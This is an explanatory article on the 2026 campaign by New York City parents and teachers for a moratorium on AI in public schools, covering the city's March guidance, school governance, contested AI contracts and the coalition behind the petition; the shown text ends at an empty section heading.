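# The 2026 campaign by New York City teachers and parents for an AI moratorium in schools

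## What happened in March 2026, and who decides what New York's schools do?

In 2026 a coalition of New York City parents, teachers and advocacy groups campaigned for a two-year halt to the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the city's public schools. In mid-March some of them took the demand to the head of the school system at a public meeting in Manhattan. The city had not yet published written guidance on AI for its teachers.

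New York has the largest school system in the United States, with nearly 1,600 public schools and more than 900,000 children, according to BK Reader's *Mayor Appoints 13 New Members to The Panel for Educational Policy*. A lower figure that also circulates, roughly 800,000, covers only kindergarten through twelfth grade, so preschoolers probably make up most of the difference. The Department of Education (DOE), which now calls itself New York City Public Schools, runs the system. It spends about $38 billion a year and has over 120,000 full-time employees, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *NYC's Education Panel Now Flexes Its Muscles*. A rule about classroom software in New York therefore applies to more children than many states have in all their schools.

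### What the argument was about

The dispute was mostly about generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces new text, pictures, sound or other material when a user asks for it. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, by the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, distinguishes generative AI from AI in the wider sense, which includes programs that find patterns or make predictions. For example, a program that uses test scores to predict which pupils will fall behind is AI in the wider sense, even if it generates nothing.

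It also matters whether pupils or teachers are using the AI. Student-facing AI is AI that pupils use themselves. One example, a reading tutor called Amira Learning that is used in some of the city's classrooms, angered several of the campaigners because young children read aloud to a chatbot instead of a teacher. Teachers can also use generative AI without involving pupils, for example to draft a lesson plan or translate a letter to parents.

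The worry that children will let a machine do their thinking applies to the first of the two uses. Concerns about personal data can apply to both, since a teacher may type in facts about a pupil. Some teachers who sided with the campaigners disliked both uses. Lauren Monaco, who teaches pre-kindergarten in Manhattan, told the news site BK Reader that teachers would have to fact-check whatever the tools produced, and that she saw no good reason to have them.

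The campaigners wanted a two-year moratorium, or temporary halt. The title of their petition, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, does not distinguish between pupils and teachers.

### The town hall

Samuels became chancellor at the start of 2026 and held ten public meetings across the five boroughs in late winter and spring, called "Conversations with the Chancellor". The DOE advertised them as discussions of safety, academic rigor and integration. AI was not on the list, so the campaigners raised it themselves.

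BK Reader's *Brooklyn Parents And Teachers Take Aim at AI in Schools* gives the fullest account of what they did at the Manhattan meeting. Kelly Clancy, Craig Garrett and several other education advocates handed out flyers. Clancy founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces and sits on a parent council in Brooklyn. Garrett, the father of a first grader in Williamsburg, had started his own group, District 14 Families for Human Learning, a couple of months earlier out of dismay at Amira. Before the meeting began, Clancy's son, a middle school student, gave Samuels the petition, which then had more than a thousand signatures.

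Samuels told the campaigners that he heard them and called the matter "a huge, huge deal". But he offered no pause, saying, "We cannot make fear paralyze us."

The protest was small. BK Reader gives no head count, but it describes a scene closer to leafleting than to a march. The campaigners held larger demonstrations later, at City Hall.

BK Reader dates the meeting to Sunday, March 15, which is almost certainly a day late. The DOE's own schedule, New York City Public Schools' *Our Schools. Our Future*, lists it for Saturday, March 14, from 10:30 to noon, at the Martin Luther King, Jr. Educational Campus on the Upper West Side. The DOE had announced that date on February 5, in New York City Public Schools' *Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels Announces Dates For Public Engagement Tour* (2026), and the reporters Zimmer and Zimmerman also gave it in *Chancellor Will Visit 2 Manhattan Schools on 5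 Borough Tour*. The tour had no stop on March 15, and its only other Manhattan meeting, which the DOE had postponed from February, took place on March 23. BK Reader describes a single event, so there is no reason to suppose that there were two protests that weekend.

### A protest against a policy nobody had seen

The city released its AI guidance on Tuesday, March 24, ten days after the meeting. Samuels had told the City Council only the day before that it was coming, as the Daily News reported in Government Technology's *New York City Public Schools Unveil Guidelines for AI Use*. The flyers were therefore not a reaction to the guidance, although BK Reader covered the two together, and the campaigners had no text to object to when Clancy's son handed over the petition.

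Schools were using AI without city rules. In many of them, administrators waiting for the city had kept their distance and left teachers to deal with AI as it turned up in pupils' work, according to reporting that Route Fifty (2026) carried that month. A Brooklyn high school English teacher wanted clear rules and complained, "I do not have backup." Without city rules, both that teacher's complaint about pupils using chatbots to get out of writing and Garrett's about software that the school itself gives to a six-year-old went unanswered.

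Liat Olenick, a teacher who lives in Brooklyn, told BK Reader that the DOE had sent out no system-wide notice. She said some parents learned of the software when their child mentioned a friend "who I read to", and the friend turned out to be a chatbot. This is one teacher's report and does not show how many families were in that position, but it helps explain why the campaigners asked for a halt without waiting for the guidance.

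Money was also an issue. At a parent council meeting in Brooklyn that winter, Garrett (2026), in *Craig Garrett on the need for human-centered schools*, complained that the city was considering multimillion-dollar contracts for unproven software while schools in the district were asking for funds to fix broken bathrooms. A local superintendent had just spoken warmly of a forthcoming "AI vision statement". So the city's policy already had some direction before March 24, and the campaigners could see what it was.

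A fair-minded critic might say that the campaigners had made up their minds before reading the DOE's guidance. The department had been working on it for about a year, according to its release (New York City Public Schools, 2026), and opened it to public comment until May 8. After the guidance came out, Clancy answered that it set a minimum for privacy but ignored what AI does to children's learning and mental health, and that this was itself an argument for a moratorium.

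### Who holds the power

In most American school districts, parents can take a demand like this to an elected school board and, if it refuses, run candidates against its members. New York City instead has mayoral control, which state lawmakers created in 2002 to replace the old Board of Education. The mayor appoints the chancellor without anyone's consent, picks a majority of the school board and sets the general direction of policy, as Chalkbeat's *Mayoral control fight?* (2026) explains. The mayor also controls collective bargaining and, with the City Council's approval, the schools' budget.

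The mayor was Zohran Mamdani, who took office on January 1, 2026. He had campaigned on ending mayoral control, but the day before he became mayor, at the same news conference where he named Samuels, he announced that he would ask the state to continue it (Bamberger and Sommerfeldt, 2026, *Zohran Mamdani Reverses Course on Mayoral Control Over NYC Schools*). Explaining the decision later, he said he could not have launched 2-K, the city's free child care for two-year-olds, without mayoral control.

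The chancellor runs the system from day to day. Samuels had been the superintendent of one of the city's local school districts, in Manhattan. The chancellor can issue, tighten or withdraw guidance on AI, but the mayor, who chose him, can direct him to do otherwise.

The city's school board, the Panel for Educational Policy (PEP), has 24 members. The mayor appoints 13, parent leaders select five, the borough presidents appoint one each, and the mayor picks the chair from a list from state lawmakers, according to Chalkbeat's *Mayor Zohran Mamdani names 13 school board members* (2026). The original law kept the panel out of management and left it to approve policies on pupils' achievement that the chancellor proposed. In 2009 lawmakers added two stronger powers: a vote on how the city uses school buildings, which covers openings, mergers and closures, and a vote on many contracts worth more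 than $1 million.

For years the panel did as mayors wished. When several of Michael Bloomberg's appointees opposed his plan for stricter promotion rules, he removed them. Since a change in state law in 2022, a mayor can no longer dismiss members just for voting against the mayor's wishes, and the panel has become harder for mayors to control. In late 2025 it turned down four contracts with companies selling AI programs, a decision that Garrett welcomed with relief. Two mayoral seats were empty in March 2026, and appointees of the previous mayor, Eric Adams, still held the rest because members' terms run to the end of June. Mamdani did not have a full slate of his own appointees until July.

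The 32 Community Education Councils (CECs), one for each local district, rank below the panel. Their members are parents and community leaders who volunteer to represent pupils from pre-kindergarten through eighth grade, according to New York City Public Schools' *Community Education Councils*. Their only real veto is over the zoning lines that determine which school a child attends. Otherwise they review programs, evaluate the local superintendent every year, advise the chancellor and the panel, and hold a town hall with the chancellor, according to New York City Public Schools' *Roles and Responsibilities of Education Councils*. By March, several CECs had passed resolutions for a two-year moratorium, but these were advisory and Samuels was free to ignore them.

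### Why the campaign aimed at the mayor

The campaigners' decision to target the mayor is easy to understand. The CECs agreed with them but could not bind anyone. The panel could bind the DOE, but mainly by refusing large new contracts, which does not affect software that a school already has or that a teacher can open free in a browser. The chancellor had said no, or something close to it. At a City Hall rally in April, Kaliris Salas, a parent in East Harlem, said that because the mayor has mayoral control, "he can just say, 'slow your horses'" (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*, Daily News).

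The campaigners had addressed their petition to Mamdani by the end of December 2025, before he took office. On the day the guidance appeared, Edgar Alfonseca of the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America called on the mayor to instruct Samuels to impose the moratorium, in a statement included in Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance*. As a candidate, Mamdani had filled in a survey for NYC Kids PAC, a local education group, in which he criticized Adams's "cavalier approach" to AI and promised to consult parents, teachers and students, according to the blog NYC Public School Parents (2026). At the April rally, a campaigner handed a copy of his answers to a City Hall adviser.

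Some of the people asking Mamdani to use mayoral control did not want him to have it. Leonie Haimson, who runs the advocacy group Class Size Matters, called his reversal on the issue "very troubling" and argued that a system without local checks is undemocratic. MORE-UFT, an opposition caucus inside the city teachers' union, the United Federation of Teachers, also accused him of flip-flopping, then demanded that he answer for AI because he was in charge. It is consistent to oppose mayoral control and still press the mayor to act while he can settle the question alone.

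Mamdani also had a reason to care how parents saw him that spring, because mayoral control of the schools was due to lapse on June 30. Four days before the town hall, Chalkbeat reported that neither chamber of the state legislature had included an extension in its budget proposal. John Liu, the state senator who chairs the committee on the city's schools, was talking with Mamdani about ways to give parents and others more of a say. This may have made Mamdani more willing to listen about AI, but nobody involved has said so. Chalkbeat's *Albany budget deal gives Mamdani 2-year mayoral control extension* (2026) reports that in May lawmakers extended his control for two years, through June 2028, without changing the panel's make-up.

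On September 2, 2026, Mamdani and Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K through eighth grade. The NYC Mayor's Office said in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) that it would affect nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system. BetaNYC's *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026) points out that the campaigners had wanted a two-year moratorium covering every grade. High schools could still use the technology in a limited, supervised way.

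## What was the Department of Education doing with AI?

The September moratorium was the city's second attempt to keep generative AI away from pupils. In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, the DOE blocked it on school devices and networks. Los Angeles had already done the same, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). The block did not cover phones or home computers. David Banks, then the chancellor, lifted it in May 2023 and said he was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential.

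That October the DOE announced an AI Policy Lab, hoping to take the lead in working out how schools should use the technology, as Klein reported in *180 Degree Turn* (2023). The department gave teachers no written rules for almost two and a half years after that, and in the meantime they experimented. Chalkbeat's *Some NYC teachers experiment with AI-powered tools, while Education Department develops guidelines* (2024) describes James Randle, a high school social studies teacher in Queens, who had tried one program that wrote basic lesson plans and another that graded essays. In *The need to create rigorous protections for the use of AI* (2026), Haimson counted 33 states and Puerto Rico with official guidance on AI in schools by January 2026. Neither New York State nor the city had any.

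The DOE created committees more readily than rules. Shortly before he left office in the fall of 2024, Banks appointed an AI Advisory Council that included people from Google and OpenAI. That same fall, the DOE proposed changes to its student privacy regulation, and parents sent more than 3,000 emails asking for stronger ones, according to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Data Privacy Work Group briefing* (2025). The dispute led to a Data Privacy Working Group attached to the Panel for Educational Policy. In June 2025 Banks's successor, Melissa Aviles-Ramos, added an AI Working Group to propose guardrails and appointed Leonie Haimson to it. The DOE's internal AI Task Force did the actual rule-writing.

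### The contracts the panel refused

The DOE kept trying to buy AI products while the committees met. On October 29, 2025, it asked the panel to approve three contracts: one for the reading tutor Amira, through a company called EPS, and one each for products from Lumi and Kiddom. The panel approved none of them. Haimson (2025), in *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night*, wrote that this was the third time the Amira contract had failed, counting withdrawals.

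All three vendors were back on the agenda for December 17, along with Khan Academy. Haimson (2025), in *Letter to PEP members on why they should vote down AI products*, called this a last-minute push before the new mayor took office. These are probably the four contracts whose defeat Garrett welcomed that winter. NYC Public School Parents (2026) reported that the panel voted down another contract in late April 2026, for an Age of Learning program for children in pre-kindergarten through second grade. The company's owner and two colleagues had come to the meeting to defend it.

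Haimson's accounts give neither the sums nor the vote counts, though Garrett's complaint about multimillion-dollar deals suggests that the sums were not small.

Refusals like these were unusual. The panel typically approves contracts easily, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education panel holds up $517 million in IT spending* (2025). When it only delayed a contract for network equipment that March, its chair, Greg Faulkner, said he was worried about the decision.

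### What was already in classrooms

The clearest case is Amira, a company that put its product in 222 of the city's schools in September 2026, according to Route Fifty's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). That is about one school in seven, and a larger share of the elementary schools, since the product teaches children to read.

In a typical session, a child wearing a headset reads a short passage aloud from a laptop or tablet, where an animated character called Amira appears next to the text. Speech-recognition software compares the child's speech with the printed words, one at a time. If the child skips a word, misreads it or gets stuck, the program plays a hint, such as pronouncing the word or breaking it into its sounds. At the end, the software scores accuracy and speed, uses the scores to choose what the child reads next, and gives the teacher a report.

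The program is attractive because it can listen to every child read aloud each day, which a first-grade teacher with 25 children cannot do. It is also much narrower than ChatGPT, because it works from a set text and a child cannot ask it to write an essay. It alarmed parents, partly because it records small children's voices and partly because of the lack of notice that Olenick had complained about. Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist with a child in a city school, writes in The Third Hemisphere's *Schools Don't Need an AI Plan. They Need a Teacher Support Plan* that he learned his son had an AI tutor when the boy mentioned "Amira" over mac and cheese.

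It is less clear what AI the reading programs of Houghton Mifflin Harcourt (HMH) contain. Its elementary curriculum, Into Reading, is the most popular of the three that the city requires schools to choose from. In September Ailish Brady, Mamdani's education adviser, said the AI components in the digital version would be turned off. HMH replied that Into Reading has no student-facing AI.

City Hall and HMH may both have been partly right. HMH also sells Writable, which gives pupils writing practice and feedback, and Waggle, which adjusts reading and math exercises to the pupil. Haimson (2026), in *Why we need a moratorium on use of AI*, lists Writable among the AI products in city schools, says the DOE was promoting Waggle to teachers, and notes that HMH is a partner of Amira. A class could therefore use AI products alongside the HMH curriculum even if the core program contained no AI. Still,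 it is remarkable that City Hall and the publisher disagreed in public about whether the city's most common reading curriculum contained AI.

Google's chatbot, Gemini, reached both teachers and pupils. According to Haimson, the DOE put it on TeachHub, its online portal for classroom tools, in early 2026 and encouraged teachers to use it. Gemini also comes preloaded on many pupils' Chromebooks, Route Fifty reports. High school students in Queens were asking it how to improve their essays, according to a New York Times article by Matthew Haag quoted in *NYC parents and activists block AI-themed high school* (Ravitch, 2026). Haimson told a City Hall rally that, according to a fifth grader's mother, his teacher had asked the class to draw a picture of a poem or, if they preferred, upload the poem to Gemini and let it make the picture.

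Linda Noble, who teaches social studies at Brooklyn College Academy, told the Daily News in Government Technology that she set up a custom chatbot named "Alice" that helps her plan lessons and comments on students' work. She said students do not use it and it does not set grades. Many schools also had MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers, including one that drafts individualized education programs (IEPs), the legally required plans for students with disabilities.

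### How software reached a school, and why nobody had a list

A principal who wants a new product first checks an online portal to see whether the DOE has approved it. If it has not, the school applies for a review. After that, the school can pay from its own budget, and the panel may never see the purchase because it deals with large contracts. This is the most likely explanation for how Amira spread to 222 schools while the panel kept refusing a contract for it. Haimson said the panel rejects the products and the DOE lets schools use them anyway.

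Software that schools already use can also gain AI features. Naveed Hasan, a member of the Data Privacy Working Group, told Chalkbeat in an article carried by the Amsterdam News that the DOE's contract for Microsoft 365 did not originally include chatbots, but the programs now have them. He compared free AI products to TikTok, which students used without regulation until school networks blocked it. Hasan wanted the DOE to consider running its own hardware and training its own experts, because it is hard to know what an outside company does with data, even when its product is approved.

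AI products could enter schools in so many ways that the department would have needed to ask its schools what they were using. There is little sign that it had done so. The AI Working Group requested a list of AI products early on. According to Haimson, the DOE official who briefed the group refused, citing non-disclosure agreements with vendors. Haimson said the official also withheld the materials the department had used to train teachers and other staff in AI, more than 84,000 of them by the official's count.

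The non-disclosure argument is odd, since the DOE posts information about its vendors' privacy agreements on its website, and Haimson herself cites the entry for HMH. But such an entry does not show which schools use a product or whether it includes AI. In March 2026 officials said they were still compiling a list (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*). By April the campaigners had compiled a partial list of their own.

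### The guidance of March 24

Ten days after the Manhattan town hall, Samuels released a 30-page document centered on a traffic-light system of categories. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* gives the categories almost in full, and the table condenses them.

| Category | What fell under it |
|---|---|
| Red: never | Deciding a pupil's placement, discipline, promotion or graduation; writing IEPs and other disability plans; determining grades; monitoring behavior; counseling and crisis intervention; selling pupils' data or training AI models on it |
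| Yellow: with careful judgment | Looking for patterns in school data; translating critical messages; adapting materials for pupils with disabilities or pupils learning English; pupils' own use of AI for research, exploration and creative projects |
| Green: encouraged | Brainstorming lessons and units; drafting messages; scheduling and formatting; translating routine notices; making materials accessible; teachers' own professional learning |

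The red list was the firmest part, since DOE officials did not expect it to change and most of it remains in the September policy, as BetaNYC's *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026) points out. It applied immediately to MagicSchool's IEP tool, which does what the DOE had just forbidden.

But some red entries were less strict than news reports suggested. The entry on grading, which was reported as a ban on AI, leaves the teacher to decide what a pupil knows and makes any AI-generated data "advisory only". That seems to allow a teacher to look at an AI assessment of an essay before marking it. Jennifer Watters, a third-grade teacher in Queens, had told the Daily News that she used AI in grading. Whether she had to stop would depend on how much of the grading the AI did.

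The rules on using AI to draft messages to families were less clear, because the announcement and the guidance differed. In the announcement, New York City Public Schools recommended AI for first drafts of non-sensitive messages. The guidance's green list covered drafts on any topic, including sensitive ones, as long as a person reviewed them. The yellow entry on critical messages mainly concerned translations, which a qualified linguist had to approve before they went out.

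Chalkbeat first reported that staff could not enter students' private information into any AI tool, then corrected the story to say that the DOE prohibited this only for tools it had not approved. The protection this rule gave students therefore depended on what approval meant.

### What the ten-step review tests

Approval required passing the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA), a review the DOE created in 2023 for all outside technology vendors. It applies to both free and paid products, a point Chalkbeat corrected after hearing from city officials.

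According to Requarth, the review's ten steps determine who files the request, what data agreement the vendor signs, how the DOE examines the cloud system the product runs on, and how it can later withdraw approval. Much of the review's content comes from state law. Vendors must sign an agreement on how they will handle pupils' information, explain what they collect and how they protect it, and meet recognized security standards, according to Samuels. Even with an approved tool, schools must respect age restrictions, keep a person in charge and review what the tool produces, News 12 reported. Teachers can look up products in the portal with their staff login. Parents have no such login, and in March the DOE had promised them a public list but not yet provided one.

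ERMA does not test whether a product is biased or helps anyone learn, so a reading tutor could pass all ten steps without anyone at the DOE checking whether it improved children's reading. DOE officials conceded that ERMA lacks these tests when they released the guidance, and promised to build the capacity to do them, the Daily News reported in GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*. Six months later, the department's website still described this as a future commitment.

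The campaigners also thought ERMA was a weak privacy check. Haimson called it "nothing but a checklist", and the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education’s AI Guidance* (2026) describes it as mostly boxes for vendors to tick. That is probably too harsh on the procedure, which also involved legal agreements and a technical examination, but it may be a fairer description of how carefully anyone checked the vendors' answers. The record of data breaches in the city's schools weakened the DOE's case.

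### What the DOE left for June

Samuels presented the guidance as "the beginning, not the end". The DOE planned four phases, starting with the March document, which set out "the foundations and boundaries", and ending with a full playbook in June. The public had 45 days, until May 8, to comment through webinars, events and an online survey.

New York City Public Schools' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimated that the survey would take three to five minutes. It had questions on how clear the guidance was, which concerns mattered most to the respondent, whether the traffic light was complete and what should come next, but none on whether pupils should use AI at all. The campaigners advised people to write in a demand for a moratorium anyway.

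The long list of unfinished topics included most of what teachers and parents were arguing about: separate rules for elementary, middle and high school, homework and cheating, pupils' use of personal chatbot accounts, and the recording of voices and faces. Without finished guidance on cheating, the Brooklyn English teacher who had complained of having no backup on chatbot-written essays still had none. The list also included cognitive offloading, which is letting a tool do mental work that a person would otherwise do and learn from. On that subject, the DOE promised research-informed advice on designing lessons so that AI supports pupils' thinking rather than replacing it.

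Requarth called the DOE's guidance a "procurement document", with ten steps for vetting vendors and almost nothing for a ninth-grade English teacher whose students can already do their homework with AI on their phones. The DOE had put students' use of AI outside school under the heading "Beyond NYCPS Authority". Requarth agreed that the city cannot police teenagers' phones, but argued that it controls assignments, tests and the school day and could redesign them. He proposed that the DOE match every dollar it spent on buying AI with a dollar to help teachers rework their lessons.

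In an interview in The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026), Justin Reich, an education researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that people who guess at the best uses of a new technology are often wrong, and that many who claim to know best practice are "making stuff up". His view can be used to defend the DOE's caution in admitting that it has no good lesson-design advice yet. It equally supports the campaigners, who wanted to know why children should use the tools before that advice existed.

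### The coalition's objections

That disagreement centers on one passage in the guidance. The DOE acknowledged that the long-term effects of AI on how children learn and think "are not fully understood" and concluded that it had to act, writing, "We will not wait for certainty that may never come." The AIM Coalition, the alliance of parent, teacher, privacy, climate and political groups behind the petition, quoted the acknowledgment in its response the same day, called it the one indisputable statement in the document, and concluded that the DOE had to stop.

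Samuels reasoned that pupils were already using AI. "AI is here," he wrote to parents, and he saw the department's job as putting safeguards around it. He also thought the technology could do some good, for example by giving targeted help to children who have fallen behind in reading and texts at the right level to pupils learning English. The DOE wrote in its guidance that "the question is not whether AI belongs in schools." Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026) objects that this is the question, and that schools have choices besides accepting AI in class or leaving pupils to face it alone. Clancy wanted the city to bear the burden of showing why AI was better for her children than a traditional classroom.

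One of the coalition's more specific objections was that the guidance set no limits by age. In the AIM Coalition's *The City's AI Guidance Throws Kids to the Wolves*, Clancy told supporters that the city was embracing AI "for kids of all ages" with few guardrails. The yellow entry on pupils' use supports her claim. It applies to kindergartners and high school seniors alike, and mentions age only in requiring "age-appropriate context". Parents, pupils and educators who spoke to Epicenter NYC were frustrated that the document was almost entirely about what staff could do. The DOE replied that rules for each age group were on the way, and that it might approve a tool for some ages and bar it for others. Leaving those rules until later was reasonable for a first installment, but it meant that through the spring principals had no citywide rule on whether six-year-olds should be using AI.

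Another complaint was that the DOE had kept the authority for itself and pushed the accountability down to schools. Katie Anskat, a high school teacher and member of the city teachers' union, said this in the coalition's statement, published by the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy. In this arrangement, the department approves the tools, but teachers are at fault if they fail to catch one that is inaccurate or biased.

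The DOE described the same arrangement as respect for teachers' professional judgment, and Samuels called the bond between teacher and pupil "the most sacred thing we have". The DOE had a point, since few teachers would want a rule that let software overrule them. But the coalition had the stronger argument on this point, because the guidance made teachers responsible for monitoring AI for bias, which ERMA does not test for and the department admitted it could not yet check itself. Natalie Milman, an education professor at George Washington University, told The New York Times that many teachers still do not fully understand what AI is or what it can do.

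The coalition also found a contradiction in the red list. One entry reserved placement decisions for qualified people. Under another, teachers, school leaders or pupils could override any "algorithmic pathway" into courses. That makes sense only if an algorithm had suggested a pathway. The two entries are compatible if software may recommend placements and only people may decide them. Even then, as the Parent Coalition pointed out, pupils cannot override a recommendation if nobody tells them it came from a machine.

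### Who helped write it

The most heated dispute was over consultation. The DOE said it had developed the guidance in "close partnership" with its internal AI Task Force, the Data Privacy Working Group and the AI Advisory Council. Haimson said officials had repeatedly promised the AI Working Group a chance to comment before publication but never gave it one.

These statements are consistent because the AI Working Group is not on the DOE's list. The chancellor had appointed the group to propose guardrails for AI, but when the department published its guardrails, it did not say the group had helped.

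It is less clear how much the DOE consulted the Data Privacy Working Group. The Parent Coalition says that the working group's members had no chance to comment either. Chalkbeat corrected its story on the day of publication to say that the group had advised on earlier privacy policies but not on the language of the guidance. Yet two people who chaired subcommittees of the group praised the process in the DOE's release, and one, Thomas Sheppard, was pleased that the department had "partnered with parents and communities". The DOE may have talked to some members but shown the text to few or none, in which case "close partnership" overstates the group's involvement.

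Chalkbeat reported that the AI Advisory Council, which informed the guidance, included people from Google, OpenAI and other companies hoping to do business with the city's schools. The DOE said the council also had scholars, educators and school leaders on it. Haimson described it as mostly department officials and vendors, and claimed that it was the only group with any real input. It looks bad when officials listen to the companies but not to the working group with a privacy campaigner on it, even though they do need to talk to the companies whose products they regulate.

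The campaigners were suspicious of more than the council. In April, Haimson wrote about Miatheresa Pate, the DOE's chief academic officer, in NYC Public School Parents' *While we rally for a moratorium on AI, DOE officials mingle* (2026). Pate had led the expansion of AI in schools under Mayor Adams and still led it under Mamdani. She had also been named a Google GSV Education Innovation Fellow, and the week the campaigners rallied at City Hall, she was in San Diego for ASU-GSV, an education technology conference co-sponsored by Google. Haimson first counted at least seven senior DOE officials there and later raised the figure to at least 18, including at least ten local superintendents. Registration cost between $2,450 and $3,850 a person, while the mayor was asking city agencies for large cuts.

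Haimson added that Google had subsidized the development of the guidance. If true, this would be the most serious of the complaints, but it has the least support. Neither the DOE's announcement nor Chalkbeat's report mentions any money from Google, though Chalkbeat carefully covered the company's place on the advisory council. The fellowship and the conference gave parents a reason to doubt that the person running the program would readily refuse Google, but they do not show that anyone at the company shaped the guidance. Under the policy the DOE adopted in September, schools and staff may not accept gifts from vendors, including free software that would otherwise cost money.

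## Who wanted a moratorium, and did they speak for the city's teachers?

The petition that Clancy's son handed to Samuels is the fullest statement of what the campaigners wanted. Haimson started it, and the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy is the first signer listed. It contains a one-paragraph request and about a page of reasons. The request is more specific than the petition's title and in some ways narrower.

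### What the petition asked for

The signers urged the mayor and the chancellor to enact "a two-year moratorium on generative AI use in NYC public schools". They set no age limit, so high school seniors would have lost access along with first graders.

The moratorium would have stopped the DOE from signing new contracts for "products or curricula that use AI". That clause didn't specify generative AI, so it would also have covered predictive software, and it would have applied to teachers' tools as well as pupils'. It is unclear whether it would have covered purchases that principals made from their schools' own budgets. This matters mostly for teachers' tools, because the next clause dealt with pupils' tools however a school had acquired them.

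Under that clause, the DOE would pause the current use of "student-facing and student data-mining AI products", including any that publishers had built into a curriculum. The campaigners used "data-mining" to mean collecting pupils' personal information for commercial purposes and to improve products, which they said breaks state law. A teacher could apparently still have asked a chatbot for ideas for a lesson on fractions, as long as they typed in nothing about the class. Monaco saw no good reason for teachers to have AI tools at all, but the petition Monaco signed would have allowed some of them.

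The campaigners' proposed moratorium had no exceptions. Read literally, it would have barred a newly arrived pupil from following lessons with an AI translator, and a pupil with a disability from dictating essays to a program that tidies up the text. The campaigners may not have intended this.

The campaigners wanted Mamdani and Samuels to spend the two years setting up "rigorous processes" for assessing what AI products do to learning, privacy and the environment, before any product went into a classroom. They did not specify who would do the assessing, what standard a product would have to meet, or what would happen if the work was unfinished after two years. They suggested that the money the city was spending on software contracts could go to child care, smaller classes or old buildings.

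### How many people signed

The coalition counted more than 1,500 signatures on March 24, up from just over a thousand at the town hall ten days earlier. Reporters at the City Hall rally on April 16 gave different totals. Touré (2026) reported nearly 2,000 in *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*, and Bamberger reported more than 2,200. On July 14 Martina Meijer, a city teacher, wrote on the MORE-UFT website that more than 4,000 people had signed.

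The number of signers was growing fast but was small next to the school system. The UFT has about 200,000 members, so even if every signer had belonged to the union, they would have made up 2 percent of it. Many presumably did not belong, since anyone could sign. The form invited but did not require signers to say whether they were parents, educators or something else, and the coalition gave totals without a breakdown. The low count is not much evidence of opposition to a moratorium, since most people who would agree with a petition never come across it.

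Five of the ten people named under the petition were schoolteachers or described themselves as educators, and three of those five gave MORE as an affiliation. Two of the three, Monaco and a third-grade teacher named Kyle DeAngelis, were UFT chapter leaders, who represent the union's members in their schools. So working teachers were at the center of the campaign from the start, but most of the educators named came from one caucus.

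### What each group brought to the coalition

AIM stands for A.I. Moratorium for New York City Schools, according to News 12 New York. AIM listed nine member groups in its March 24 statement, which is on the website of one of them, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy. Haimson co-chaired that group and ran another member, Class Size Matters, so the list makes the alliance look a little larger than it was.

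She was still probably its most useful member, because she knew the state's student privacy law and the DOE's contracts and had a seat on the AI Working Group. Clancy's group, Parents for AI Caution, focused on research about learning. When the DOE's guidance cited a Brookings Institution report, Clancy pointed out that the report's main conclusion was that the risks of generative AI for children currently outweigh the benefits.

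Climate Families NYC objected on environmental grounds. Its program director, Olenick, who was also a teacher and parent, argued that a school system buying AI products was paying for more data centers, and reminded Mamdani of his promise of "Green and Healthy Schools". The New York chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America took part through its Tech Action working group. Edgar Alfonseca, speaking for the group, objected to spending public money on large technology companies and wanted the city to hold hearings for parents like those it had held for renters.

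Other members had political connections. Touré reported that the Alliance for Quality Education, a statewide advocacy group, had endorsed Mamdani for mayor and that New Yorkers for Racially Just Public Schools had met with his campaign. NYC Kids PAC had the survey in which Mamdani had criticized Adams's handling of AI. These connections help explain how a campaign with 2,000 signatures got a meeting with a City Hall adviser.

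The members did not all want the same final outcome. Smitha Varghese Milich of the Alliance for Quality Education was pleased that the DOE had banned the use of AI to write disability plans, and wanted the department to assess products before recommending them, which would allow products that passed. Garrett asked whether there was any responsible way to use a technology that he considered unaccountable, biased and often wrong, which suggests that no assessment would have satisfied him. Haimson told News 12 New York that there should be no AI in the classroom until students had rigorous protections. All three could support a two-year pause because it postponed the question of what should follow.

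### The parent councils

By March 24, five of the 32 Community Education Councils, the local parent bodies, had also passed resolutions calling for a moratorium, according to the coalition's statement. The coalition named only one, the council for District 20 in Brooklyn, and gave no dates for the votes. Two members of that council, Clancy and Alina Lewis, had also signed the petition. Lewis complained that the DOE had ignored councils' requests to meet the chancellor about AI.

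More councils seem to have followed in the spring. In a June opinion piece in City & State (2026), elected officials from the City Council and the education councils described parent councils "across the city" turning parents' anger into resolutions for a moratorium. They also said that a letter from City Council members to the mayor had support from both Republicans and democratic socialists. The writers were advocates for a moratorium, and the phrase "across the city" leaves the number of councils unclear.

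Some parent and neighborhood bodies worried about AI but did not want to stop it. In January, Community Board 12, which advises the city on northern Manhattan and is not a school council, voted 35 to 0 for clear guidelines, public forums and a broader AI Working Group (*Resolution on Use of AI in K-12 Public Schools*, 2026). CEC3, the parent council for District 3 in Manhattan, had earlier acknowledged "potential opportunities and challenges" and asked for responsible use in *Regarding Responsible Implementation of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools* (2024).

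The Citywide Council on High Schools, a parent body, supported the DOE's plan for a new high school focused on AI. Some of its members objected in NYC CCHS Minority Reports' *Stop the Steamrolling!* (2026) that the council had voted without adequate notice or public input, and without acknowledging that the plan depended on closing a girls' business school. The vote does not contradict the resolutions, since a parent can favor one AI-themed high school and still want chatbots out of first grade. But it does mean that the campaigners could not claim to speak for all the city's elected parents.

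### What the teachers in the coalition argued

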